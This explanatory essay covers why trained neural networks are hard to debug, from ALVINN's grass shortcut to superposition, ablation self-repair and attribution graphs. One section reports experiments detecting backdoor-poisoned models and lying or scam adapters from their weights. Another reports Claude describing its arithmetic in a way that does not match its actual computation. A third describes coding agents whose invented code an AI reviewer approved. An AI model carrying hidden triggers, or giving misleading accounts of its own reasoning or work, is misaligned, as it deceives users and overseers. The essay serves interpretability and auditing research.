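# Why learned AI systems resist step-by-step debugging, and what correction by feedback can and cannot fix

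## What does step-by-step debugging need, and what is missing in a trained network?

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and fixing it. In ordinary software, a programmer can use a debugger to pause the program mid-run, inspect the values in memory, and then continue one instruction at a time.

Nobody writes the part of a neural network, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that determines its behaviour. A training procedure produces that part by adjusting a huge collection of numbers until the outputs look right. When such a system states a falsehood or steers a car off the road, its developers usually have no faulty line of code to look for. They mostly correct it by training it on more examples and on ratings of good and bad answers.

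### A bug in five lines

This program, in the language Python, should average a list of temperature readings.

```
1  def average(readings):
2      total = 0
3      for r in readings[1:]:
4          total = total + r
5      return total / len(readings)
```

Given 10, 20 and 30, the averaging program returns 16.67 instead of 20. The programmer runs it again on the same numbers to check that the error recurs, then sets a breakpoint, a marker where the debugger pauses the run, on line 4. At the first pause, the variable `r` holds 20 when it should hold 10, the first reading. The value of `r` comes from line 3, where `[1:]` means "from the second item on". The programmer deletes `[1:]`, confirms that the program now returns 20, and reruns its other tests to check that the change didn't break anything else.

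Ko's *Debugging*, a chapter of a software engineering textbook, separates three things that the word "bug" can mean: the defect in the code (line 3), the bad state it produces during the run (a total of 50 instead of 60) and the failure that a user sees (16.67). A defect doesn't always cause a failure. Given 0, 20 and 40, the broken program returns the correct average. Debugging is a search from the failure back to the defect, and the simplest method, slow but dependable, is to step forward one instruction at a time until the program does something it shouldn't.

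Step-by-step debugging depends on knowing what each intermediate result ought to be. Zeller's *Scientific Debugging* illustrates this with algorithmic debugging, in which a tool starts from a wrong result and has the programmer judge each intermediate result behind it. In Zeller's example, a sorting function turns 2, 1, 3 into 3, 1, 2. The programmer says that sorting 1, 3 should not have given 3, 1, that sorting 3 alone should give 3, and that inserting 1 into a list holding only 3 should not give 3, 1. Since the insertion calls no other functions, the defect must be inside it. Zeller concedes that the method scales badly. For a compiler, the programmer would have to say whether four megabytes of machine code are correct. But all stepwise debugging uses the same logic. If a result is wrong and everything that went into it was right, the error happened at that step.

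Step-by-step debugging relies on properties of ordinary code that programmers usually take for granted. The parts have meaningful names, such as `total`. The program flow, meaning the order in which instructions and branches run, often differs between inputs, so knowing which lines ran narrows the search. At each step, somebody can say what the value should be, even if nobody wrote it down beforehand. A repair can also be local, so that fixing line 3 of a five-line program leaves the other four lines unchanged.

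### How a neural network works

A small network from around 1990 is a good example because it had the basic parts of today's systems and its designer had to debug it. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, a network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. A computer shrank each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels and fed the 960 brightness values to five "hidden" units. These fed 30 output units, which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van turned towards the centre of the most active cluster of outputs.

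Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. A unit adds up the products that reach it, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result, called its activation. Activations change with every image, but the weights stay fixed after training. One run of this arithmetic from input to output is a forward pass, and ALVINN did 25 per second. A version with four hidden units had 3,994 weights, according to Waibel's lecture slides, *ALVINN*. Large language models have billions of weights. They take text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and output a probability for each possible next token.

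The weights come from gradient descent. Training usually starts with random weights, runs the network on an example and measures the error, which is how far the output is from the desired one. It then calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. For ALVINN, the desired output was the human driver's steering, and about five minutes of driving was enough to train the network without anyone defining lane markings for it.

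Language models go through more than one round of training. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest round, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It picks up grammar, facts and many habits this way, but not how to respond like a helpful assistant.

Fine-tuning then continues training the same weights on chosen material, such as a few thousand questions paired with answers that people judged good.

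Reinforcement learning does not use a model answer. The system produces its own output and receives a score, called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had already sketched a machine that learned from rewards and punishments. He noted that, without some other channel, the machine could receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. Correction by feedback, as used below, means both fine-tuning on judged answers and reinforcement learning.

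### One rule, written twice

Suppose a car should chime when a door is open and the car is moving. As code, the rule takes two lines.

```
if door_open and moving:
    chime()
```

A network can implement the rule "chime if the door is open and the car is moving" with one unit that has two inputs, each 1 for yes or 0 for no. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds a constant, and chimes if the total is above zero. With a door weight of 2, a motion weight of 1 and a constant of −2, an open door on a moving car gives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, and every other combination gives zero or less. Weights of 2 and 2 with a constant of −3 also work, as do 0.7, 1.9 and −2.1, and in each case no single number represents the "and" in the rule.

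Training can also pick these three numbers. They all start at zero and are adjusted by a rule that is cruder than gradient descent but easy to follow by hand. If the unit wrongly stays silent, the rule adds 1 to the constant and to the weight of every input that is on. If the unit wrongly chimes, the rule subtracts 1 from the same numbers. The training examples are an open door on a moving car (chime), a closed door on a moving car (silence) and a closed door on a parked car (silence).

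On the open door the total is 0, so the unit stays silent, and all three numbers rise to 1. On the closed door of the moving car the total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the unit chimes, and the motion weight and the constant drop back to 0. With a door weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere, it now gets every training example right. But when somebody parks and opens the door, the total is 1, so the unit chimes even though the car isn't moving.

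This is a learned fault, meaning unwanted behaviour that comes from training and not from an error in the code that runs the network. The training examples never included a parked car with an open door, so a unit that responds to the door alone fitted all of them. The fix is to add that example and continue training. When training goes through the four examples in order, the unit needs ten more corrections and ends at 2, 1 and −2, which obey the rule. These corrections change all three of the unit's numbers, but they change its behaviour for only one of the four inputs.

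With so few numbers, a person who knew the two-line rule could have spotted that a motion weight of zero cannot be right. But people train networks to recognise roads or write essays because nobody can write down the rules for those tasks.

### A complete trace, and no step to call wrong

Whoever runs the chime network, or even the largest language model, can log every activation. They can also repeat the run if they fix the random draws that select each token and keep the hardware and software the same. So a network has an execution trace, and a more complete one than most programmers collect, but no one specified what its intermediate steps should be. An engineer can check that 0.5 times 0.8 came out as 0.4, but there is no standard for judging whether 0.4 was the right value for that unit to pass on, because no one decided what the unit was for.

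Suppose we apply Zeller's questions to ALVINN after the van swerves on a straight road. The output is wrong, and it came from five hidden units. But if one of those units held 0.8, nobody can say whether it should have, so the procedure stops one step back from the failure.

Tracing program flow gives little help, because the code that runs a network consists mainly of loops that multiply and add, and it executes much the same lines in the same order whether the answer is good or bad. Some large models do switch between blocks of weights depending on the input, but that choice also depends on learned numbers. Delta debugging, another technique on Ko's list, compares a run that works with a run that fails and looks for the values that differ. In the averaging program, that would soon lead to `total`. In a network, two different inputs can produce different activations nearly everywhere, and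 a single activation often helps represent several unrelated things, which researchers call superposition.

In his 1950 paper on the imitation game, Turing proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it. He warned that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, he wrote, the aim is instead "a clear mental picture of the state of the machine at each moment", which he admitted takes a struggle to achieve.

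One debugging technique carries over to trained networks. In another of Zeller's examples, the programmer pauses the run, changes a suspect value from 3 to 2 and lets the program continue, to see whether the failure goes away. Anyone with access to a network's activations can do the same, but they have to work out for themselves what the value represents.

### The grass beside the road

Pomerleau encountered these problems in 1991. He recalled in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* that his test vehicle suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge, and he had to grab the steering wheel to avoid a crash.

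Pomerleau gives the explanation in his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992). He had trained the network on less than two miles of highway, with grass along the left side the whole way. In the camera image, the grass made a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The triangle grew as the van drifted left, so its size was a very good guide to how sharply to steer right. On the bridge, a concrete barrier replaced the grass. On test images with a guardrail in that corner, the network's steering error more than doubled.

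He reached this conclusion by testing the network's responses to many different images and by looking at its weights. He could look at the weights as pictures because those from the camera to one hidden unit form an image of the same shape as the camera's. The network had four hidden units, so there were four pictures, and the upper corners stood out in all of them. The thesis argues that neural networks are "not just black boxes", which was fair for this network, but few networks since have been as easy to inspect.

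None of the weights in the pictures was wrong, since relying on the grass had produced good steering on the road where Pomerleau trained the network. A hand-programmed system of the period would have had one routine to detect lane markings and another to turn their position into a steering angle, so if it swerved at a bridge, the programmer would have looked for the fault in one of those two routines. Pomerleau changed the training images instead. Three times out of four, his program altered an image before showing it to the network, recolouring an existing patch or painting in a new one, usually towards the upper corners, so that the grass was no longer a dependable clue. He had also tried random speckle, but that made the steering worse because it hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible. The old network had driven about four miles before failing at the bridge,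 while the new one crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles, until the road changed width.

Engineers still repair networks much as Pomerleau did. For *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) interviewed people who maintain such systems and concluded that existing tools often reveal that something is wrong but don't adequately explain why. One interviewee's model did badly on names that sounded like they came from a particular ethnic group, so the interviewee found more data with such names and retrained it. The study is preliminary, with only four interviews, all with academic researchers.

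### When the model is not at fault

A deployed model runs inside ordinary software that routes requests to servers, carries out the arithmetic on particular chips and picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Bugs in this software can look exactly like learned faults to a user. Telling the two apart is useful because engineers can debug the software step by step.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an unusually detailed example. In August and early September 2025, users complained that the company's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic attributed the problem to three overlapping bugs in the serving software, not to the models themselves.

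One was a routing error. From August 5, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for very long inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. Routing was also "sticky", so a user who was sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. Engineers corrected the routing logic.

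Another bug came from a bad configuration on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer, which put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English questions, or obvious syntax errors in code. Engineers undid the configuration change on September 2 and added a test for unexpected characters.

The last was a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. To choose the next token, Claude's software needs a shortlist of the most probable ones, and it used an approximate method to find them quickly. On TPUs, with certain settings, that method sometimes returned a completely wrong list. A workaround added in December 2024 had masked the problem until late August, when engineers removed it, believing that they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on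 unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. But the engineers reduced it to a small test program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on the TPU. They rolled the change back and switched to an exact method. Although the bug was in the middle of the model's arithmetic, they could still tell that the step was wrong, because there is a correct answer to which number in a list is the largest.

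None of this was visible from outside. The symptoms differed by platform and appeared at different rates, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause and at first seemed routine. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong.

In spring 2026 it seemed to happen again with the programming tool Claude Code. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes weeks of angry complaints and cancelled subscriptions before the company acknowledged the cause. The developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the trouble lay in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. That is mostly right, but the details in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* are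 less clear-cut than in 2025.

Only one of the three causes was an ordinary coding error. The software should have cleared Claude's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code review and several kinds of tests missed the bug, and finding it took more than a week. But the bug was visible in the code, and Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 found it when later given the relevant code. Another cause involved no coding error. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, and users disliked the result.

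The remaining cause was a line that Anthropic added on April 16 to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The line limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. The engineers then removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each on a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop from this line, so they removed it, which was as easy as deleting `[1:]`. But the reason a word limit made the model worse at programming lay in its weights, where they could not set a breakpoint. They had to vary the input and observe the output, as Pomerleau did with his road images.

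## If every number in a network can be read, why can its reasoning not be followed?

Anyone who has a network's weights can log every number in a forward pass, but few of those numbers correspond to a step of reasoning that a person would recognise. This is largely because of how trained networks store information.

### Three features in two numbers

A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as "this text is in French". Trained networks often store more features than a layer has numbers, so the features can't each have their own number. Their patterns overlap instead, which is called superposition. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied it in networks small enough to work through. The case of three features stored in two numbers requires only school geometry.

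Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, so each feature can be an arrow from the sheet's centre. Three arrows overlap least when they point 120 degrees apart. Feature A is then (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The network stores an input by adding up the arrows of its active features. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored point by that feature's arrow, number by number, and adding the results. If only A is active, the stored point is (1, 0), and the reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. A final cut-off turns negative readings into zero.

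| Active features | Stored numbers | Readings for A, B, C | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly. Two active features are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out, giving the same result as if none were active.

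In the usual notation, the stored numbers are *x* = *Wf*, where *f* lists the strengths of the features and the columns of *W* are the arrows. The readings are ReLU(*W*ᵀ*x* + *b*), where ReLU is the cut-off and *b* is a set of constants, all zero here. *W*ᵀ*W* has ones on its diagonal, and its other entries, all −0.5, are the interference between features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the cut-off essential because it removes small interference before it can do harm.

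Training produces this arrangement because most features are rare. Suppose each of the three features is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. When at least one is active, it is the only one about 99 times in 100, and the reading is exact. A network that gave A and B a number each would never confuse them, but it would lose C every time. *Toy Models of Superposition* found that networks store more extra features as the features become rarer, and that the arrows form regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedrons. The paper suggested that some of this regularity might be specific to its toy model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) has since proved, again only for toy models, that features must form regular groups when the model uses its full capacity.

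Superposition can produce a fault that isn't in any single part of the network. Suppose a later unit acts on feature A only if its reading of A exceeds 0.6. The unit works when A appears alone but fails when feature B is also present, because B lowers the reading. Yet the direction for A, the direction for B and the threshold are all reasonable choices.

A log of the activations doesn't settle which features were active either. The stored numbers 1 and 0 can mean that feature A is active at strength 1, or that A is active at strength 2 while features B and C, each active at strength 1, together cancel half of it. Later layers process the numbers the same way in both cases, and an engineer reading the log can't tell which case occurred.

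### What a single neuron stands for

The two stored numbers in the example are the activations of two hidden units, or neurons. The first neuron holds 1 when A is active and −0.5 when either B or C is. If A were French text, B legal language and C sarcasm, the neuron would react to all three, and an engineer watching it could not give it a sensible name. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

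A concept can also be spread across several neurons. Reading B takes both neurons, because B's arrow has a part in each, so neither is "the B neuron". t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, an article about an OpenAI experiment, describes both effects in ordinary language models. Even simple concepts are split among neurons in different parts of the network, and certain neurons represent several things. In the averaging program, by contrast, `total` held a running total on every pass through the loop.

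### Parts that cover for one another

Programmers who don't know what a line does can disable it and see what breaks. Researchers do the same with parts of a network and call it ablation. They often ablate attention heads, the components of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

Disabling part of a trained network may not reveal what that part does, because other parts can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was disabled, another layer compensated. Training methods that randomly switch units off could lead a network to develop such backups, but the effect appeared in models trained without those methods.

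Switching off part of a network to measure its importance can give a misleading result. In an invented example, an attention head adds 4 points to the score of the right answer. When a researcher switches it off, a later layer adds 3 points that it didn't add before. The score falls by only 1 point, so the head appears to have contributed 1 point instead of 4.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation when they ablated individual heads in models of several families and sizes. On average, the compensation restored only part of the lost effect, but the amount varied a lot from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the loss. Researchers therefore cannot apply a fixed correction to their measurements.

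Part of this repair has a mundane cause. Just before the output, a language model rescales its activations to a standard size, and removing a head can change that scaling so that everything left counts for more. Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to small sets of neurons that perform what they call anti-erasure. *The Hydra Effect* had already reported that late layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token. If removing a head leaves these layers less to lower, they lower the score by less, and it recovers a little even though no other part has taken over the head's job.

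Disabling several heads at once avoids some of this problem, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which looks for the heads that help a model recover from corrupted input, disables four, six or all eight heads of a layer at once. There are 70 ways to choose four heads out of eight, and the study samples three of them.

### Reordering the units

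ALVINN, the network that steered Pomerleau's van, had five hidden units. Swapping the first and second, along with all the weights into and out of each, would not change how the van steers. The five units can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, all of which produce the same steering. In general, *n* hidden units have *n*! orders, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵ for 32 units, and each hidden layer can be reordered independently of the rest. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

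A unit's position in its layer means nothing in itself. A function's position in an ordinary program usually doesn't matter either, but the function has a name that other code uses to call it. If an engineer trains the same network twice from different random starts, what unit 3 does in one copy may be done by unit 27 in the other, or by no single unit. Comparing the two files number by number, as programmers compare two versions of a source file, shows differences almost everywhere without explaining them. Software that analyses weights has to allow for this, and *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) does so by treating each hidden layer as an unordered set.

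This is probably the least serious of the obstacles described here for someone studying one network, since its units keep their positions. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks trained to play Atari games and asked which game each one played. Claude identified the game correctly in 14 of 20 attempts on the original weights and in 6 of 8 on reordered copies.

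### A network that can be read

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could write a working neural network. They gave Astra the rules and source code of a miniature version of the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. Astra had to write all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the game, in one reply, with no training and no way to run the network. The network scored 517 points.

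Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. Astra did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that the team had made up, so it was not recalling a network it had seen before.

Only 815 of the weights in Astra's network are nonzero, and only six of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Two track which way the ball is moving. The other four compute the column where the ball will come down, allowing for bounces, and the second layer moves the paddle there. The inputs that represent the bricks aren't connected to anything. Many weights are in the hundreds, so a unit is either fully on or fully off, like an `if` in a program.

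Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working separately, to translate the network back into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Each took a few minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tested. The models translated networks that played badly just as exactly, including their flaws, even one that scored a single point.

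Zeller's questions work on a network like this. If the paddle went to the wrong place, a programmer could check whether the prediction units had the right column. If they did, the fault would have to be in the second layer.

A network that the MIT team trained on the same game in the usual way, by reinforcement learning, has very different weights from Astra's. Nearly all of them are in use, with a typical size of 0.08 and none as large as 9. Yet the two networks have the same layers and do the same kinds of sums. The reordering symmetry also applies to both, and it didn't prevent the translation into Python. So the opacity comes from training, not from the format. Astra decided what each unit was for and then chose weights to match. Training adjusts all the weights at once to improve the result, and it doesn't reward a tidy design over a tangled one that scores the same.

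Developers can also train a network to be more orderly, but the result may be less capable. OpenAI designed its experimental "weight-sparse transformer" of 2025 to be easier to follow than the usual language model, in which most neurons connect to every neuron in the neighbouring layers. According to t3n, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao said it was at most as capable as GPT-1, a model from 2018.

Writing every network by hand would avoid the problem, but it works poorly for recognising handwritten digits. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network for this task, again without training or access to the images. Its three attempts classified 50% of the images correctly on average. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82%, and a trained network of the same size gets 97%. Breakout can be won with a short strategy that can be written as a program, but nobody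 knows a comparable set of rules for telling a 4 from a 9.

### What AI models can read in trained weights

AI models might be able to interpret weights that are too tangled for people. The MIT team reported that Astra could look at the raw weights of a small trained network and name the game it played, and Goworek and colleagues confirmed this. Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the game 12 times out of 12 when shown networks for Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway three times each. Shuffling the numbers within each layer reduced both models to chance, so their answers did come from the weights.

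But the first layer of these networks can almost be read as a picture. Each input is one square of a 10 by 10 board, and the prompt listed which inputs stood for the player's piece, rewards and obstacles. Weights for a square keep their small starting values if nothing ever appears there during training. A simple heatmap of the first layer shows Breakout's paddle along the bottom row, much as Pomerleau's pictures showed the grass.

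The team trained networks on three games outside the original experiment to test whether Astra could identify more than the layout. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that otherwise means "do nothing". Astra found all nine holes and named the game in each of three runs. But it wrongly concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it and avoids the action that actually hits it. In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while the ship fires at it. Astra described the route down past moving hazards almost perfectly, but called the game Frogger every time and never identified where the hazards came from.

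Astra did better once, in one of three runs on a shooting game whose player never leaves the middle row. It inferred from the strong weights for "up" and "down" that they must do something other than move the player, and correctly guessed, with only 64% confidence, that they fire shots.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar split in Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed trained small image classifiers of about 125,000 weights and gave Claude every weight as text, but no tools. Claude was good at local arithmetic and worked out, for example, that one network had received only about three training updates. It was much worse at saying what a network was about.

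One classifier sorted satellite images by type of land and was right 99.57% of the time. Claude found a feature in it that responds to green and feeds the fifth output, which stands for trees. Claude called that output "frog" because it had wrongly concluded that the network sorted animal photos like those in CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small pictures.

A further test shows that Claude took such names from the standard order in which CIFAR-10 lists its ten classes. Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, which left everything the network had learned intact. Claude still recognized that the four vehicle outputs belonged together, but it named the outputs in the standard order, so it called automobiles deer and trucks horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all nine wrong. A reader who followed the computation from the pixels to the output would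 not have needed the order.

Claude reported that it read the first and last layers closely and barely traced the middle. This isn't conclusive, because Ahmed ran most tests once and no reader could be expected to trace 125,000 weights without a calculator. In one experiment, Kundu gave Claude Python to calculate with, along with the middle layers of three small language models. In all 15 runs, Claude found the head that copies repeated text, using a standard method that the prompt never mentioned. But when asked what language each model had learned, it answered "English" all 15 times, although one had learned Python code and another had learned Japanese in Roman letters.

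So tools help with structure, but models still fall back on familiar answers. Models trained specifically for the task may do better. Ahmed cites Weight Oracles, which are language models fine-tuned to read weights and allowed to use ordinary code for some of the arithmetic. They simulated small networks with up to 99% accuracy.

### Looking for a poisoned model without running it

Weight reading would be most valuable for checking a model for hidden faults before anyone runs it. Goworek and colleagues tried this with two small language models, one of which they had poisoned to produce gibberish in response to a certain keyword. Astra had to identify the poisoned model by reading the weight files, without executing any code.

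When the poisoned examples had been mixed in throughout training, Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs. It noticed that a few rare tokens had well-trained weights in one model and looked untouched in the other, but it mistook those tokens for the trigger. The difference probably came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary.

In a harder version, the team trained the clean model a little further on poisoned examples. Its weights then differed from the original's by small amounts everywhere, and Astra was right 7 times out of 10. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six, and the team does not count this result as good evidence. Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that the suspect model had learned to stop its answers early.

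The team also tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Two gave a model a harmless personality, and two made it lie or run a scam. Given a pair, Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would rarely do so well, though all 32 cases used the same four adapters. When adapters misbehaved only after a trigger, Astra was right in 13 of 32 cases at one setting and 17 at another, no better than guessing. It did not find the trigger or describe what the malicious model did in any of the tests.

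Kundu reports a better result on a related task. In 6 runs out of 6, Claude identified which of two versions of a small Google model had been fine-tuned to flatter its user, whereas the MIT team's Astra had failed 4 times out of 4. Claude had Python, the model's vocabulary and the weights connecting that vocabulary to the rest of the network. This is promising for audits with proper tools, but a real audit is much harder, since an auditor usually has only one model, with no clean copy for comparison, and does not know whether anything is wrong with it. Repairing a model is even harder, and *WeightBench* (2026) found that AI models still lack the precision to fix a network's faults without damaging the rest.

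### Games that were programs to begin with

The same AI models are very good at a task that sounds similar. Decompilation turns a program's processor instructions back into source code that people can read. In September 2026, volunteers finished decompiling the 2001 game *Super Smash Bros. Melee* after more than six years, with Astra's help towards the end. Their code compiles into a file that is byte-for-byte identical to Nintendo's original, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Smash Bros Melee gets fully decompiled*.

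Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes a larger project, in which the developer Maurice Heumann used AI agents from the start to rebuild a 2009 *Call of Duty* game. The first month's code was pleasant to read, but it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the logic and omitted other parts, and an AI reviewer had approved it. Heumann then added an automatic check that compiled each function and compared it with the original byte by byte. Three months into the project, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched.

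A game can be decompiled because programmers wrote it as source code, divided into functions with definite jobs, and a compiler translated that code into numbers by fixed rules. Anyone who reconstructs the source can check it exactly by compiling it and comparing the result with the original file. A trained network's weights were not compiled from source code. There may be no program much shorter than the network itself that does the same thing, and no compiler can turn an explanation like "this output means frog" back into weights for comparison.

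Testing such a sentence requires running the network. Ahmed could show that the apparent frog was a tree because satellite images of trees activated the feature. Most research on the insides of networks starts from activations recorded on real inputs, and some of it now produces attribution graphs, which are partial maps of how features influenced one another on the way to an answer.

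## How much of a network's computation can today's tools reconstruct?

Attribution graphs are the closest thing researchers have to a debugger's trace for a large language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build one. A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

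### Building an attribution graph

Besides attention layers, a language model has multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information that attention has brought to each token. Superposition makes the neurons in MLP layers hard to interpret, so the researchers train a substitute for these layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Haiku's has 30 million units, but it is trained to activate few at once, averaging about 235 per token. The researchers treat each unit as a feature and name it by looking at the texts that activate it.

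The transcoder takes the activations *x* that enter a layer and computes feature strengths *a* = JumpReLU(*Ex*), where *E* is a table of learned weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Other learned weights turn the strengths from this layer and earlier ones into *ŷ*, an estimate of the MLP layer's true output *y*. Training lowers the squared error ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² plus a penalty on active features. The penalty keeps the list of active features short enough to read, but the estimate is imperfect, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku.

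Next, the researchers replace the MLP layers with the transcoder. In an 18-layer research model, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. So for each prompt they study, they measure the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's at every layer and add it back as an "error node". They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The patched model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but nobody can say what the error nodes represent.

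If the attention patterns and the rescaling between layers are held fixed, a feature's direct influence on a later feature is its strength multiplied by a weight. Suppose a feature of strength 2 contributes 3 to a later feature through a weight of 1.5, a second feature contributes −1, and an error node contributes 0.5. The later feature receives 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, and an engineer can account for all of it except the 0.5 from the error node.

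Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. Software keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, counting indirect routes, and drops the rest. For one prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and the default setting left 55. A score for how completely the graph accounts for its nodes' inputs was 0.87 with light pruning and 0.70 with the default. Researchers then sort the remaining features into groups by hand.

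The graph describes the patched copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a group of features in the original model, often by reversing the sign of their strengths, and check whether later features and the output change as predicted. Zeller's programmer tested a suspect value in much the same way, by changing it in the middle of a run.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

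Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. The attribution graph shows two parallel routes. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other computes the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature for that pair, which feeds "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95.

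The network needs the feature for the pair because a single feature working directly from the two numbers could not detect every sum of 5 without also responding to other sums. A feature adds one contribution from each number and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Those two totals use the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two pass the threshold, at least one of the other two must as well, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The network has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits as an intermediate step.

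Reversing the "ends in 6" features mostly spared the route that estimates the sum's rough size, and Claude confidently output 98, as if the last digits being added were 9 and 9. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, but Claude output 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the exact numbers.

When asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before, so this explanation doesn't describe how the model got its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without any such guide.

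The 6-and-9 feature is also active outside arithmetic problems, as when it helps Claude predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5, in this case 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-and-9 feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. The feature is like a shared routine in a program, so a fault in it could affect both sums and citations.

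Zeller's questions can be answered here because anyone can say what the last digit of 36 + 59 should be. But even in this easy case, the researchers at first mislabelled features. Based on examples of text, they thought the 6-and-9 feature meant "the sum ends in 5". They saw the difference only after plotting its activity on all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. For most of the things people ask a chatbot about, no such plot is available.

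### What the graphs leave out

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. Anthropic estimated at the time that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of work. The resulting graph covers only that prompt, so a reworded question needs a new one.

Error nodes can far outnumber the other nodes. In one test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with erratic spelling and capitals, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had seen little text like that in training, but strange inputs are often the ones an engineer most wants to trace.

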